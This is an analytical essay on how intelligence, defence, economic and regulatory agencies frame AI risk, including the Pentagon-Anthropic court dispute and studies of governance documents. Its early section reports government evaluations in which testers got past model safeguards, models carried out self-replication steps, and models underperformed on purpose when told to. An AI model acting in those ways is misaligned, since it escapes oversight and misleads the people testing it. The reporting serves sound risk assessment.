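AISI also got past the developers' safeguards on every system it tested. Its experts needed about ten minutes to find a method that reliably made one model answer forbidden questions about biology, and more than seven hours to do the same with another model released six months later. The increase shows that safeguards can improve, but a determined state could still put in the hours needed to get past them.

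To assess loss of control, AISI tested whether models could carry out the steps needed to copy themselves onto other computers, such as obtaining and paying for computing power. In simplified conditions, success rates rose from about 5 per cent in 2023 to 60 per cent in 2025. Models could also underperform on purpose when testers told them to, though AISI did not find them doing so unprompted. A model that hid its abilities in this way could pass a safety test it should fail. These results concern what models can do and provide little evidence of how often they would try.

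AISI's researchers have since moved to longer simulated attacks. *Measuring AI Agents' Progress on Multi-Step Cyber Attack Scenarios* (2026) describes a mock company network that an attacker needs 32 steps to take over. With the same computing budget, OpenAI's GPT-4o, from August 2024, completed an average of 1.7 steps, and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, from February 2026, completed 9.8. Two months later, Mythos became the first model to complete all 32, in three of its ten attempts.

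On 1 December 2026, the NCSC announced that two models had solved the hardest hacking test AISI had built. KBY Technologies' *NCSC AI Cyber Step Change* reports that AISI had not planted a flaw in this test for the models to find. The NCSC called the result "a significant step up in cyber capability" and advised organisations to expose less of their technology to the internet.

Defenders can use these abilities as well. In two British government pilots, AI helped to find and fix more than a thousand possible weaknesses in public systems. AISI's *Harnessing frontier AI for cyber defence*, written with the NCSC, argues that organisations that prepare now can keep an advantage over attackers. It is less certain that organisations will prepare, since many of the autumn's victims had not fixed known weaknesses.

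### Incentives, secrecy and surveillance

A spy chief who predicts a catastrophe that never comes can always say that the warning helped to prevent it. Warnings also support requests for money and staff. One of McCallum's critics, Adler (2026), wrote in *MI5 is woefully underprepared for the next foreign terror threat* that the 2026 speech "read like the script of a spy movie".

But there is some evidence that working analysts do not exaggerate. In *Accuracy of Forecasts in Strategic Intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes checked 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports against what later happened. The analysts did well, and when they erred, they mostly gave probabilities that were too cautious. Those forecasts dealt mainly with foreign politics over fairly short periods, so analysts may do worse with a technology that has no precedent. And the public warnings about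 AI come from agency heads, who choose their words for effect, unlike analysts writing classified reports.

The NCSC's record on AI is also more sober than the speeches. It has said repeatedly that attackers are exploiting old weaknesses, which suggests it isn't only trying to frighten people. The message could also be self-serving, since the NCSC's main advice has always been to fix those weaknesses. Its forecasts are hard to check. In January 2024 it said AI would "almost certainly" increase the "volume" and "impact" of attacks, which was a fairly safe forecast because it didn't specify how large an increase would count.

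Secrecy makes the agencies' claims even harder to check. *Spook season with McCallum* (2024), an editorial in the left-wing Morning Star, complained that MI5 makes politically charged claims on evidence that is "too sensitive to share". The worst modern example is the British government's 2002 dossier on Iraqi weapons. Lord Butler's official review later found that the dossier had made the intelligence look firmer than it was by leaving out warnings about the limits of the evidence. More recently, trust in MI5 has also suffered after it gave courts false evidence in a case about an informant accused of abusing his partner.

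Outsiders can check intelligence agencies' claims about AI more easily than they could check the claims about Iraq. AISI publishes many of its results, software companies announce the flaws they repair, and independent researchers can test most of the same models. This lets outsiders check the claim that models are becoming better at hacking. They still have to take claims about what particular terrorists or states are doing with the models largely on trust, although a committee of parliamentarians can examine some of the secret material.

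The agencies' own activities can also cause harm, which threat assessments seldom cover. For several years the US National Security Agency kept quiet about a flaw in Microsoft Windows so it could use it for spying. The agency's tool leaked, and in 2017 criminals and states used it in attacks around the world. One of these, WannaCry, forced the National Health Service to cancel about 19,000 appointments and cost it an estimated £92 million. Agencies with good AI models will find many more flaws, so they will have to decide more often whether to report them or keep them secret. GCHQ's published policy is to report flaws unless there is an overriding reason not to, but outsiders cannot see how often it keeps them secret.

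Surveillance raises a similar difficulty. In 2025 McCallum described MI5's automated searches of images and messages only as a benefit, and they probably were one in the investigations he mentioned. MI5 can reply that British law already makes officials weigh the intrusion, since a minister and a judge must normally both accept that a warrant is necessary and proportionate. This safeguards the people named in a warrant, but a judge who considers one warrant at a time does not have to decide whether the whole system of AI-assisted searching justifies the loss of privacy.

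## Defence ministries: falling behind rivals as the main risk

Defence ministries are also security agencies, but they mostly warn that their own forces will adopt AI too slowly, while intelligence services warn about what AI might do. News that China's army is using language models gives an intelligence chief a new threat to report, but it may lead a defence minister to conclude that the ministry should buy similar technology.

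The case for adopting AI quickly is that military strength is relative. An army that gets drones two years after its enemy may lose a war before it catches up, and the enemy has no reason to wait while it finishes its tests. Even in peacetime, a state that falls behind may tempt a rival to attack. Since a war between great powers could kill millions, defence officials can sincerely regard rapid adoption as a way to prevent a catastrophe. Some attacks also arrive too quickly for people to respond, which is why warships since the 1980s have carried guns that can fire automatically at incoming missiles.

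### What the Pentagon ordered

Pete Hegseth, the American defence secretary, made this case in an AI strategy issued on 9 January by the Department of War (2026), the Trump administration's name for the Defense Department. He called military AI a race and told the armed forces to become "AI-first". Seven projects would lead this work, each with six months to show users a first demonstration. One would develop AI agents for managing battles, including the "kill chain", the steps between finding a target and striking it. Another would give leading commercial models to the Pentagon's three million military and civilian staff.

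Hegseth wanted new models in use within 30 days of their public release, and made this a main criterion for future purchases. Officials who refused a request for data from the Pentagon's AI office would have seven days to justify the refusal. Military exercises that made no serious use of AI would have their funding reviewed. He gave no total budget, but pointed to money Congress had already approved.

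A new "Barrier Removal Board" would meet monthly and could waive any requirement not in a statute. Hegseth told officials to approach risk "as if we were at war" and to treat slowness as a greater danger than "imperfect alignment", meaning AI that does not reliably do what people intend. He did not estimate either risk. The public text does not discuss human judgement over the use of force or the escalation of conflict, though the classified annexes may cover more.

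Other American rules do deal with human judgement. A Pentagon directive, revised in 2023, requires that autonomous weapons allow commanders and operators to exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment" over the use of force. But it is a directive, not a statute, so it seems the board could waive it. Congress can set firmer limits. Courtney's *The AI Acquisition Nexus* discusses Hegseth's demand for wartime speed alongside binding provisions in the defence act for 2026, which the board cannot waive.

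The Pentagon used to describe the trade-off differently. Introducing an earlier AI strategy in 2023, Kathleen Hicks, then the deputy secretary, said that "unsafe systems are ineffective systems", as Joint Base San Antonio reported. The 2003 invasion of Iraq provides good evidence for her view. American Patriot missile batteries, working largely automatically, shot down a British jet and an American one, killing the three men aboard. An army that cannot trust its air defences has to switch them off or keep its own aircraft away, and it loses some of its advantage either way.

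Speed can also leave people too little time to catch a mistake. In November 1979 a training exercise ran by accident on the computers that watched for Soviet missiles, and American officers saw what looked like a full-scale attack. They had time to check with the radar and satellite crews, who had seen nothing. In 2024 Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that people, not AI, should control the decision to use nuclear weapons. The pledge did not cover the smaller clashes between drones or ships that might lead a president to that decision.

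### Britain and NATO

British ministers have ordered much the same in milder language. In the UK government's *Strategic Defence Review oral statement*, John Healey, then defence secretary, told Parliament that the advantage would go to whoever equipped their forces with new technology fastest. An independent team wrote the review, published in June 2025, and the government accepted all 62 recommendations, according to Shephard Media's *UK Strategic Defence Review puts emphasis on autonomy, airpower and munitions*.

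Chatham House's *I was part of the team behind the UK Strategic Defence Review* (2025) attributes the urgency to slow procurement. British defence projects worth more than £20 million take an average of 6.5 years to procure. At that pace, a project begun when ChatGPT appeared would deliver in 2029.

The largest AI project is a "digital targeting web", due in 2027 at a cost of about £1 billion. It would connect sensors, the people or systems that make decisions, and weapons, so that a drone could spot a tank and the nearest suitable gun, aircraft or ship could fire at it. Whittaker's *AI and defence insights from the Strategic Defence Review 2025* describes the aim as faster decisions, made "at machine speed". According to Diplomat Magazine's *Cyber AI and submarines*, the ministry is also to spend a tenth of its equipment budget on novel technology and £400 million a year on a new innovation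 body, and the reviewers wanted a group of "digital warfighters" in place by July 2026. Britain's main commitment on human judgement is a policy in place since 2022, which requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in weapons that identify, select and attack targets but leaves commanders much room to decide what the context calls for.

NATO gives reliability a more prominent place. Its AI strategy, revised in July 2024, aims to speed up adoption but keeps six principles of responsible use from 2021. These include reliability and "governability", which means that people can detect unintended consequences and disengage or deactivate a system that misbehaves. But NATO has no inspectors to enforce the principles and relies on each member's armed forces to apply them. In 2025 its leaders also endorsed a plan to bring new technology into service within about two years, which is fast for an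 alliance of 32 countries but far slower than Hegseth's 30 days.

This puts defence ministries close to treasuries on regulation. Hegseth's warning about moving too slowly closely resembles the US Treasury's statement, two months later, that failing to adopt productive technology is itself a risk. In Britain, *The Strategic Defence Review 2025 two pager* (2025) gives defence spending an economic aim too, presenting the government's doubling of investment in autonomous systems as a way to boost exports.

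A treasury that dislikes regulation usually wants companies to decide for themselves how to develop and sell AI. The Pentagon, by contrast, wants fewer restrictions on its own use of AI, and in 2026 it tried to force one company to remove its restrictions.

### The dispute with Anthropic

American defence and intelligence agencies had used Anthropic's Claude models since 2024, and in July 2025 the company won a Pentagon agreement worth up to $200 million. Its terms let military users analyse foreign intelligence and conduct offensive cyber operations, but always prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. The fullest public account of what followed is the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026), by Judge Rita Lin. She found that the Pentagon had given Anthropic a Top Secret clearance while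 those prohibitions were in place, and had not treated the prohibitions as a security risk.

In autumn 2025 the Pentagon asked Anthropic to permit "all lawful uses" instead. In his January strategy, Hegseth ordered officials to put similar language into every AI contract within 180 days. Anthropic gave up most of its restrictions but kept those two. On 24 February Hegseth gave its chief executive, Dario Amodei, three days to agree, threatening otherwise to declare Anthropic a supply-chain risk or to invoke the Defense Production Act to make it supply Claude without the restrictions. The threats were hard to reconcile, since they implied that Claude was both a danger to the armed forces and essential to them.

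Amodei refused. On 27 February President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation and barred military contractors from doing any business with the company.

Anthropic was concerned about accidents and abuse. Amodei argued that Claude could not yet carry out lethal autonomous warfare reliably, and that a mistake could have grave consequences. The company also worried that AI makes possible kinds of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. If so, a promise to use Claude only lawfully would protect Americans less than it seems to.

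The Pentagon was concerned about depending on a supplier. Emil Michael, its under secretary for research, wrote in a four-page memo that Anthropic might disable Claude or change its behaviour "in the middle of ongoing warfighting operations". He later said that in December Anthropic's leaders had expected the Pentagon to call them for permission, in real time, if it needed an exception to either restriction. Michael was also alarmed that an Anthropic executive had questioned a contractor's use of Claude in a military operation. Press reports linked the episode to the capture of Venezuela's president, Nicolás Maduro, in January. Amodei told the Pentagon that Anthropic did not object to how the Pentagon had used Claude there.

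Commanders do not want equipment that might need its maker's approval during a battle, but Lin found that Anthropic had no means of switching Claude off. Once the Pentagon has installed a model, the company also cannot alter it or see how the armed forces use it. The government eventually conceded that the technology was no riskier than any other "black box" model. Its case came to depend on whether it could trust Anthropic. In May the government's lawyer told the appeals court that there was a "very real prospect of new red lines", according to Axios' *Government doubles down on Anthropic blacklisting in court arguments* (2026).

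### Two courts, two answers

Hegseth had used two laws, so Anthropic sued in two courts, which disagreed.

| | District court, San Francisco | Appeals court, Washington |
|---|---|---|
| Law | Section 3252, a 2010 procurement provision | Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act of 2018 |
| Whose actions count as a risk | "an adversary" | "any person" |
| Early ruling | 26 March: for Anthropic | 8 April: refused to suspend the designation |
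| Main ruling | 27 August: designation unlawful | 25 September: designation lawful, by 2 votes to 1 |

In San Francisco, Lin ruled that the government had punished Anthropic for its public criticism, which the First Amendment protects. She doubted that officials really feared sabotage. On 4 March, the day after the formal designation, Michael had emailed Amodei a draft contract and written, "I think we are very close here". Within weeks the government was discussing how to use Mythos in sensitive work. Lin accepted that the Pentagon could choose any supplier, and Amodei had repeatedly offered to help it switch.

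The Washington judges were more willing to defer to the Pentagon from the start. The Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse's *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War* records that in April they weighed a "relatively contained risk of financial harm" to one company against judges interfering in military supply during a war. In September Judge Gregory Katsas wrote for the majority that the 2018 law requires no bad motive. He relied on the fact that Anthropic shapes Claude's behaviour. On the point about remote access, he replied that the armed forces need new versions and that Anthropic trains each one. Reuters' *US appeals court upholds Pentagon’s blacklisting of Anthropic* (2026) quotes his concern about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly" and causing operations to fail.

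The majority also said the Pentagon could do more than change supplier, because its contractors had built Claude into their own products. It said Hegseth could make a "clean break" instead of examining each use. Judge Karen Henderson dissented. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026) reports that she thought the law was aimed at deceptive and subversive acts, not at a contractor that openly enforces its terms. She warned that Anthropic's replacement would have to accept the Pentagon's demands or risk the same label.

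On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, arguing that the ruling gives the secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors (Bot Mutiny, *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label*, 2026). The court had not decided by 20 November, when Morse thought it would probably agree to rehear it (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, 2026). Until it does, the designation under the 2018 law stands.

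Both sides argued that AI models are unpredictable. Bloomberg Government's *Appeals Court Skeptical Anthropic Can Block US Supply-Risk Label* reports that at the May hearing Katsas said the model might not work as the government wanted, and Judge Neomi Rao called it "a fundamental black box". Anthropic had given much the same reason for keeping Claude out of autonomous weapons. The reasoning applies equally to every other model that Hegseth wants in service within 30 days. The Pentagon and its cloud suppliers test each new version of Claude before approving it, and the 30-day deadline leaves them less time to find a fault or a hidden bias.

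The Pentagon has the better argument about who should decide. An elected government should control how its armed forces fight, and Amodei himself wrote that the Pentagon, not private companies, makes military decisions. But if suppliers can't set limits, the limits that remain are the law, which Anthropic thinks is out of date on surveillance, and the Pentagon's own policies, which its new board can waive.

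### Does regulation lose the race?

In *Mutually Assured Deregulation*, Gilad Abiri, a law professor in China, calls the wider argument for speed the "Regulation Sacrifice". He takes national security as the goal and asks whether removing safeguards achieves it. He argues that the sacrifice makes sense only if a technological lead lasts, regulation slows innovation substantially, and racing ahead makes a country safer overall, and he rejects all three assumptions.

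Abiri's best evidence is that the performance gap between American and Chinese models fell from 9 to 2 per cent in thirteen months, so a country that gives up safeguards permanently may gain an advantage that lasts less than a year. This is a good argument against letting AI companies skip safety work, but a weaker one against quick military adoption. If both sides can get similar models, the side that puts them to use first may well win, and that is the race Hegseth described. A lead of a few months could also matter a great deal if AI systems began to speed up AI research.

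Abiri is less convincing when he argues that clear rules reduce uncertainty and can spur invention. He acknowledges that much of the research concerns environmental regulation, and studies of the GDPR, the European privacy law, suggest the opposite, at least in the short run. The effect probably varies from rule to rule, and a requirement to test a targeting system before a war is very different from a requirement to put a consent form on a website.

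His third point is that deregulation also helps a country's enemies. In the near term it removes defences against cyber attacks and disinformation. Later, he expects, frontier models could guide small groups through making a biological weapon, and nobody would stop them without checks on DNA orders or on the models themselves. In the long run, states racing towards artificial general intelligence would deploy systems they could not control. Every state that cuts safeguards to get ahead adds to these dangers for all the others, hence the title. The argument's weakness is that one country's restraint does not bind its rivals, which matters a great deal if a pathogen is designed with a foreign model. It hardly matters for dangers that start at home, such as a flawed model in a country's own missile defences, because the country benefits from its own caution.

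Khlaaf and West (2025), in *Safety Co-Option and Compromised National Security*, object that nobody has decided how much danger from military AI is acceptable. They cite Chauncey Starr, a nuclear engineer who worked on the Manhattan Project and supported the atomic bombing of Japan, but still proposed a limit on the risk from nuclear power. He set it at the level of risk people accept in everyday life, about 100 deaths a year per million people. Experts could measure the risk, but in a democracy the public and its representatives had to decide whether to accept it. Khlaaf and West argue that AI companies and some AI safety organisations have taken over that decision, invoking a race with China and "existential" risks to justify lower standards. Models that fail in combat or that an enemy can tamper with would then weaken America.

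The comparison makes the cold war look safer than it was, because the ceiling applied to power stations, while the weapons programme exposed soldiers and civilians to fallout from its tests. Engineers can also measure how often a valve fails much more easily than how often a language model will misread a battlefield. Khlaaf and West would presumably answer that a system whose failures nobody can measure does not belong in a weapon. They also reject human performance as the standard, because AI fails in different and less predictable ways. That goes too far, because a system that misidentified civilians half as often as tired soldiers do could reduce the number killed by mistake.

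This argument weakens both sides' positions in the Anthropic dispute. It implies that a company should not set the limits on military AI, but it also applies to Hegseth's statement that slowness is riskier than imperfect alignment. That statement is itself a decision about how much danger is acceptable, and he gave no threshold.

### Deterrence and the pursuit of dominance

The most developed case for competing comes from people who take loss of control seriously. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang (2025), in *Superintelligence Strategy*, list rival states, terrorists and uncontrolled AI systems as three threats to national security. Dan Hendrycks is an AI safety researcher, Eric Schmidt is a former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang was running Scale AI at the time, which sold its services to the Pentagon. They think voluntary pauses by companies cannot stop governments from competing. They argue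 that AI will help determine both economic and military strength, so a state that abstains will be at the mercy of one that competes. They therefore favour AI-enabled weapons, and domestic chip factories to reduce the danger of depending on Taiwan.

Hendrycks and colleagues do not want any state to race for superintelligence, meaning AI vastly better than people at nearly all mental work. A state that built such a system could lose control of it, which would endanger everyone, or keep control and dominate everyone else. Either prospect would give its rivals reason to sabotage the project first, with cyber attacks or even strikes on data centres. They call this Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and think the threat of sabotage could keep all sides from trying.

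Nuclear deterrence works partly because a missile launch is easy to recognise. A training run is much harder to identify as a bid for supremacy, so a government might strike too late or attack an ordinary commercial data centre by mistake. Hendrycks and colleagues recognise some of this and propose openness about data centres, building them far from cities, and clear warnings of how each side would respond. These measures would require trust between Washington and Beijing, which a race tends to destroy.

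Their programme would also have governments track advanced chips, press companies to protect their models from theft and block malicious users, and write legal rules for AI agents. On safeguards they are closer to Abiri than to Hegseth, though they accept the competition that Abiri wants to leave. They also give a reason to worry about Hegseth's repeated description of his aim as "Military AI Dominance". He was writing mainly about using existing models, which is far short of a monopoly on superintelligence, but Chinese officials who read the strategy may doubt that America would stop there.

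## Which risks each kind of agency names and which it leaves out

Treasuries and defence ministries both worry that rules will slow the adoption of AI, though they want AI for different purposes. Most other fears are less widely shared. In the table below, "central" means at least one agency of that kind builds its advice around the risk, and "mentioned" means one names the risk but gives it little weight. "Absent" means a leading public statement by an agency of that kind leaves the risk out, and a dash means there is no clear evidence either way. The table counts the US Treasury's work on banks under financial authorities.

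| Risk | Productivity bodies and treasuries | Competition regulators | Financial authorities | Intelligence and cyber agencies | Defence ministries |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Job loss | Central | – | – | Absent | – |
| Market concentration | – | Central | Central | Absent | – |
| Fraud and consumer harm | Mentioned | Mentioned | Mentioned | – | – |
| Financial instability | – | – | Central | – | – |
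| Cyberattack | – | Absent | Central | Central | Mentioned |
| Biological and chemical weapons | Mentioned | Absent | – | Central | – |
| Loss of control | Mentioned | Absent | Mentioned | Central | Mentioned |
| Falling behind rivals | Central | – | Mentioned | Central | Central |
| Over-regulation | Central | Mentioned | Central | Absent | Central |

The risks an agency leaves out are mostly those outside its remit. Britain's competition regulator left safety and security to others in its 2023 report, and MI5 head Ken McCallum's 2025 remarks on AI did not discuss jobs, markets or regulation.

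The same mark can also cover different worries. On concentration, competition regulators worry mainly about prices, while financial authorities worry mainly about outages. Views also differ between countries. Job loss is central only because of India's finance ministry, and Australia's Productivity Commission is much less worried about it. Over-regulation is central for the US Treasury, but the Bank of England has left open whether AI needs more guardrails.

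The US Council of Economic Advisers and the Pentagon both worry about falling behind rivals, and companies have noticed that one argument can appeal to both. *Mutually Assured Deregulation* quotes Amazon telling the US government in 2025 that the country's "economic and national security interests are best served by" technological dynamism and open markets.

### Counting risks in American documents

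A comparison of a few prominent documents depends heavily on which ones a researcher picks. *Mapping U.S. Federal AI Governance Against Sector Vulnerability* (Hung, Chowdhury and colleagues, 2026) avoids much of this problem by covering 684 American federal documents from AGORA, a Georgetown University archive of laws, bills, executive orders and agency papers on AI. The documents' last major activity fell between January 2020 and 20 January 2026.

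A language model, Claude Sonnet 4.5, scored each document on its coverage of 24 risks. A document scored 1 if it did not mention a risk, 2 if it mentioned the risk briefly without specific measures, and 3 if it described explicit measures, typically in a paragraph or more. A general passage about oversight did not count unless it addressed the risk itself.

| Risk | Not covered | Brief mention | Explicit measures |
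|---|---|---|---|
| Security flaws in AI systems | 352 (51.5%) | 259 (37.9%) | 73 (10.7%) |
| Competitive dynamics | 433 (63.3%) | 210 (30.7%) | 41 (6.0%) |
| Dangerous capabilities | 561 (82.0%) | 83 (12.1%) | 40 (5.9%) |
| Misalignment (AI pursuing goals that conflict with people's) | 646 (94.4%) | 28 (4.1%) | 10 (1.5%) |
| Inequality and job quality | 648 (94.7%) | 29 (4.2%) | 7 (1.0%) |
| Concentrated power and unfairly shared benefits | 663 (96.9%) | 20 (2.9%) | 1 (0.2%) |
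| Interactions among several AI systems | 675 (98.7%) | 8 (1.2%) | 1 (0.2%) |

"Competitive dynamics" here means a race in which companies or states cut corners on safety. Market power is closer to the category for concentrated power. Jobs and misalignment received almost equally little attention, so the counts don't show that security concerns simply displaced economic ones. The documents predate the alarm over Mythos in April 2026, and a similar count today might well find more about misalignment.

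The figure for jobs has limitations too. Because the scoring was based on risks, a bill that funded retraining without discussing lay-offs might have scored 1. The count also gives a minor bill that never passed the same weight as a major executive order.

The scores' reliability is uncertain. CSET, the Georgetown centre behind AGORA, explains in *Mapping the AI Governance Landscape* that researchers chose Claude after comparing five language models with six human reviewers on only six documents. According to the MIT AI Risk Initiative's *AI Governance Map*, which presents the wider coding project, a systematic validation is still under way. The initiative also found that the model tends to mark a risk as covered wherever a text uses the language of governance.

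That bias makes the low figures for jobs and misalignment more believable, since the true ones may be even lower. But it casts doubt on the count of 251 documents covering competitive dynamics, because the model may have included some that merely urge America to beat China. The MIT AI Risk Initiative rejects its own result for "governance failure" because the model misunderstood the category, yet Hung and colleagues still list it among the four most common risks. Their appendix also swaps the description of fraud with that of cyberattacks and weapons, so it is hard to be sure which category appears in 160 documents and which in 112.

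Hung and colleagues also scored the documents by sector. National security appears in 415 of them and finance in 93, although a panel of 272 experts rated finance "extremely vulnerable" to 17 of the 24 risks. The scores reflect the sector a document concerns, not the agency that wrote it, so a congressman's bill about Pentagon software counts as national security. The counts therefore don't show that security agencies write most American AI policy. AGORA also leaves out general banking law, which probably covers some of what the AI documents omit.

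### What text similarity can and cannot show

A Harvard-led team tried another method in *An Instrument to Evaluate Governance Proposals*, scoring policies on national security, safety, antitrust, civil rights and industrial policy. With advice from 24 experts, they defined 31 things a policy might contain, such as export controls or incident reporting. They then cut 91 model policies into overlapping 200-word passages.

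The team used a language model to turn each passage and definition into a vector, a list of numbers that represents its meaning. They compared the vectors by cosine similarity, which is 1 when two vectors point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. For each definition, they kept the policy's best-matching passage, and they combined the results into a score out of 100 for each theme.

Of the 91 policies, 73 scored highest on the theme the team had assigned them. Most of the exceptions were safety policies. The 20 safety policies averaged 54.7 for national security and 53.3 for safety. The team considers this overlap a real feature of AI policy, because protecting a system from hackers serves both its users and the country. They are probably right, but their definitions of both themes include cyber security, so some overlap was bound to appear. The 1.4-point gap also means little,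 since most comparisons between a policy and a definition scored between 40 and 65, partly because the models used for such comparisons compress differences.

Similarity scores measure whether a document covers a topic, not how it treats that topic. A law that tightened export controls could score much the same as one that abolished them. A treasury paper that dismissed loss of control in one paragraph might also score about the same as an intelligence paper that warned of it, especially since a single passage can raise a long document's score. The scores also don't show whether anyone enforces a law or has the money to do so.

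### The closest evidence on separate agencies

No published content analysis seems to compare economic and security agencies. Recent studies mostly compare places. *Regulating AI* (2026), for example, found that American states' policy documents discuss the benefits of AI in more depth than its risks. For government services, 83 per cent of the documents covered benefits and 47 per cent covered risks. *Intelligent Cause Prioritisation?* identifies a group of African "Development Champions" whose strategies present AI mainly as a source of growth. Neither study shows whether a finance ministry and a security service in the same place describe AI differently.

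*Looking through a policy window with tinted glasses* (Schiff, 2023) is the closest earlier study. It covers 63 documents from 2016 to 2020 that the American government had listed as important to its AI strategy. Innovation was the dominant theme in 40 of them, ethics in 12 and geopolitics in four. The most common "problem" was the need to realise AI's benefits.

Schiff also found that broad ethical aims narrowed when individual agencies took them up. The highway safety regulator could deal with the safety and cyber security of driverless cars, but not with inequality. Military bodies considered whether operators would trust autonomous weapons, and how to avoid killing civilians. This fits the idea that agencies notice the risks they can already address. However, Schiff coded the documents alone and calls the evidence tentative.

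Schiff also found that the Defense Department, the Department of Homeland Security and the Office of the Director of National Intelligence were unusually active on ethics, which fits less well with this pattern. In a 2019 paper, the Air Force cautioned that AI "is not the solution to every problem". The Pentagon had much the same job in 2019 as in January 2026, when Hegseth told it to put speed first. An agency's mandate therefore explains only part of how it describes AI, and its political leaders can change the rest quickly.

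### One cyberattack, several problems

If criminals used AI to shut down a company that processes payments for most of a country's banks, the central bank would want to know how long the banks could manage without it. A competition regulator might ask why the banks had no other supplier. An intelligence agency would try to identify the attackers and work out whether they would strike again, while a defence ministry would want to know if a foreign state was behind them. A productivity body would probably notice the attack later, as lost output to weigh against the cost of better protection.

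A good response would need answers to most of these questions, but each matters separately because its answer can decide who acts or who pays. The drug company Merck put its losses from NotPetya, a 2017 cyberattack that Western governments blamed on Russia, at about $1.4 billion. Its insurers refused to pay, citing an exclusion for hostile or warlike acts. In 2023 a New Jersey appeals court ruled for Merck, finding that the exclusion covered only military action.

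Accidents can do as much damage as attacks. In July 2024 a faulty update from the security company CrowdStrike crashed about 8.5 million Windows computers and grounded thousands of flights. The disruption was a serious matter for financial and transport regulators, but intelligence agencies had little to investigate once it was clear that it was an accident.

An agency that sees cyberattacks as a cost may reasonably tolerate some of them, because stopping the last few would cost more than it saved, while one that sees them as hostile acts will worry that tolerance invites more. The security view is stronger on this point, because attackers adapt and will look for whatever a government has decided not to protect. But the same reasoning can justify almost any amount of spending on defence, and the economic agencies are right to ask how much is enough.

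### Risks that no agency owns

No agency in Britain or the United States clearly has both a duty to reduce the risk of loss of control and the power to do so. Four of the five kinds of agency name this risk, but none appears to have a standing power to stop a developer from training a model because of it.

The institutes that test models do not consistently address loss of control. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) notes that South Korea's AI safety institute has it in its mandate, whereas America's CAISI concentrates on cyber security and weapons, including biological and chemical ones. The paper considers loss-of-control scenarios only weakly plausible on the evidence so far. It still recommends analysing them separately from misuse, which makes sense because catching malicious users does not stop a system from evading its own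 operators. Under an American executive order of June 2026, the National Security Agency decides which models count as frontier models, but developers submit them for testing voluntarily, according to the Arms Control Association's *U.S. Signals More Cautious AI Governance*.

*Most AI governance doesn't govern* (2026), a wider survey, suggests why such gaps persist. It scores 21 prominent laws, declarations and company policies against 29 risks, from 0 for no mention to 3 for enforceable provisions. The average score is 0.64, and eleven risks score close to zero throughout, including AI that deceives its overseers and coordinating the response to an international AI emergency. The survey concludes that governance depends on what institutions can already do rather than on the size of the risks. The scores are one person's judgement, but Guo and Zhang found something similar in official texts.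 European documents focus on conformity assessment, which checks a product against legal requirements, and Chinese ones on labelling AI-generated content. A danger that fits neither procedure could easily receive less attention.

Alignment and control scored highest of the survey's eight groups of risks, at 1.04, even though misalignment barely appears in the federal documents. The company policies probably explain the difference. Anthropic's scored 2.3 on alignment and control, compared with 1.3 for the EU's AI Act. The companies that create this risk may therefore come closest to being responsible for managing it, although they can change their policies at any time.

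Treasuries, defence ministries and intelligence agencies all have reasons to fear that their country will fall behind in AI, but none of them is responsible for reducing the danger of countries racing each other. A competition regulator might treat an agreement between companies to slow down as a cartel. Diplomats could negotiate limits with other countries, but other departments would have to accept those limits.

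Some of the risks that these five kinds of agency leave out are the responsibility of other agencies. Labour ministries deal with lay-offs, and health departments with epidemics. But these agencies may not have the power to act early enough. A health department can stockpile vaccines, but it normally has no say over whether a developer releases a model that could help someone make a virus.

Giving each risk to a single agency would have drawbacks too. In 2003 the United States moved its disaster agency, FEMA, into the new Department of Homeland Security. Critics later blamed the department's preoccupation with terrorism for part of the poor response to Hurricane Katrina. Britain's new AI Threat Assessment Centre could have a similar problem inside MI5, whose officers are used to looking for human enemies. An economic agency might instead neglect the risk of an unprecedented catastrophe, since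 it would have to weigh that risk against growth it can measure every quarter.

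## How cost-benefit analysis handles catastrophic AI risk

Officials weighing an unprecedented catastrophe against measurable growth would normally use cost-benefit analysis, which compares a policy's gains and losses in money. The method can handle catastrophes, and on fairly ordinary assumptions it justifies spending a great deal to prevent them, but governments have published almost no such calculations for AI.

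### The standard method

Analysts deal with uncertainty by calculating an expected value: they multiply the value of each possible outcome by its probability and add up the results. A 1 per cent chance of losing A$1 billion has an expected cost of A$10 million, so a government that cared only about expected value would pay up to A$10 million to remove the risk.

To include deaths, analysts use the value of a statistical life, which they derive from what people will pay for small reductions in their own risk of dying. If each of 100,000 people would pay A$58.70 to avoid a 1-in-100,000 chance of death, together they would pay A$5.87 million to prevent one death on average. Australia's Office of Impact Analysis set this as the current figure in *Value of statistical life* (2026). It bases the figure on a 2007 research review and updates it for wage growth.

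Analysts also discount future costs and benefits, giving them less weight the later they arrive. The Office illustrates the whole method with an imaginary safety rule that prevents 24 workplace deaths over nine years and costs industry A$24 million. At a discount rate of 7 per cent a year, the rule has a net benefit of A$85.7 million. Real rules of this kind are fairly easy to assess, because analysts can use accident records to estimate how many workers would otherwise die.

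### How catastrophe drops out

Estimates of the probability of an AI catastrophe vary widely. *How Much Should We Spend to Reduce A.I.'s Existential Risk?* (Jones, 2025) cites a survey of more than 2,500 AI researchers whose median estimate of existential risk was 5 or 10 per cent, depending on the wording of the question. In a 2022 forecasting tournament, the median AI expert put the chance that AI would cause human extinction by 2100 at 3 per cent, while the median "superforecaster", someone with an excellent record of predicting events, put it at 0.38 per cent. An official who uses any of these numbers will have to defend it, and may find it safer to leave the risk out of the analysis.

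Analysts also have no past AI catastrophes to count, whereas a transport department can compare crashes at a junction before and after it installs traffic lights. The lack of a catastrophe so far is only weak evidence that the risk is small.

Much of the harm from an AI catastrophe would fall on people whom a national cost-benefit analysis leaves out. The British Treasury defines the social value of a proposal as its value to residents of the United Kingdom. If a catastrophe killed 1 per cent of the world's population, an Australian analysis on the same principle would count only about one death in 300. Every government that counts only its own residents will undervalue prevention, and each has a reason to hope that another will pay for it.

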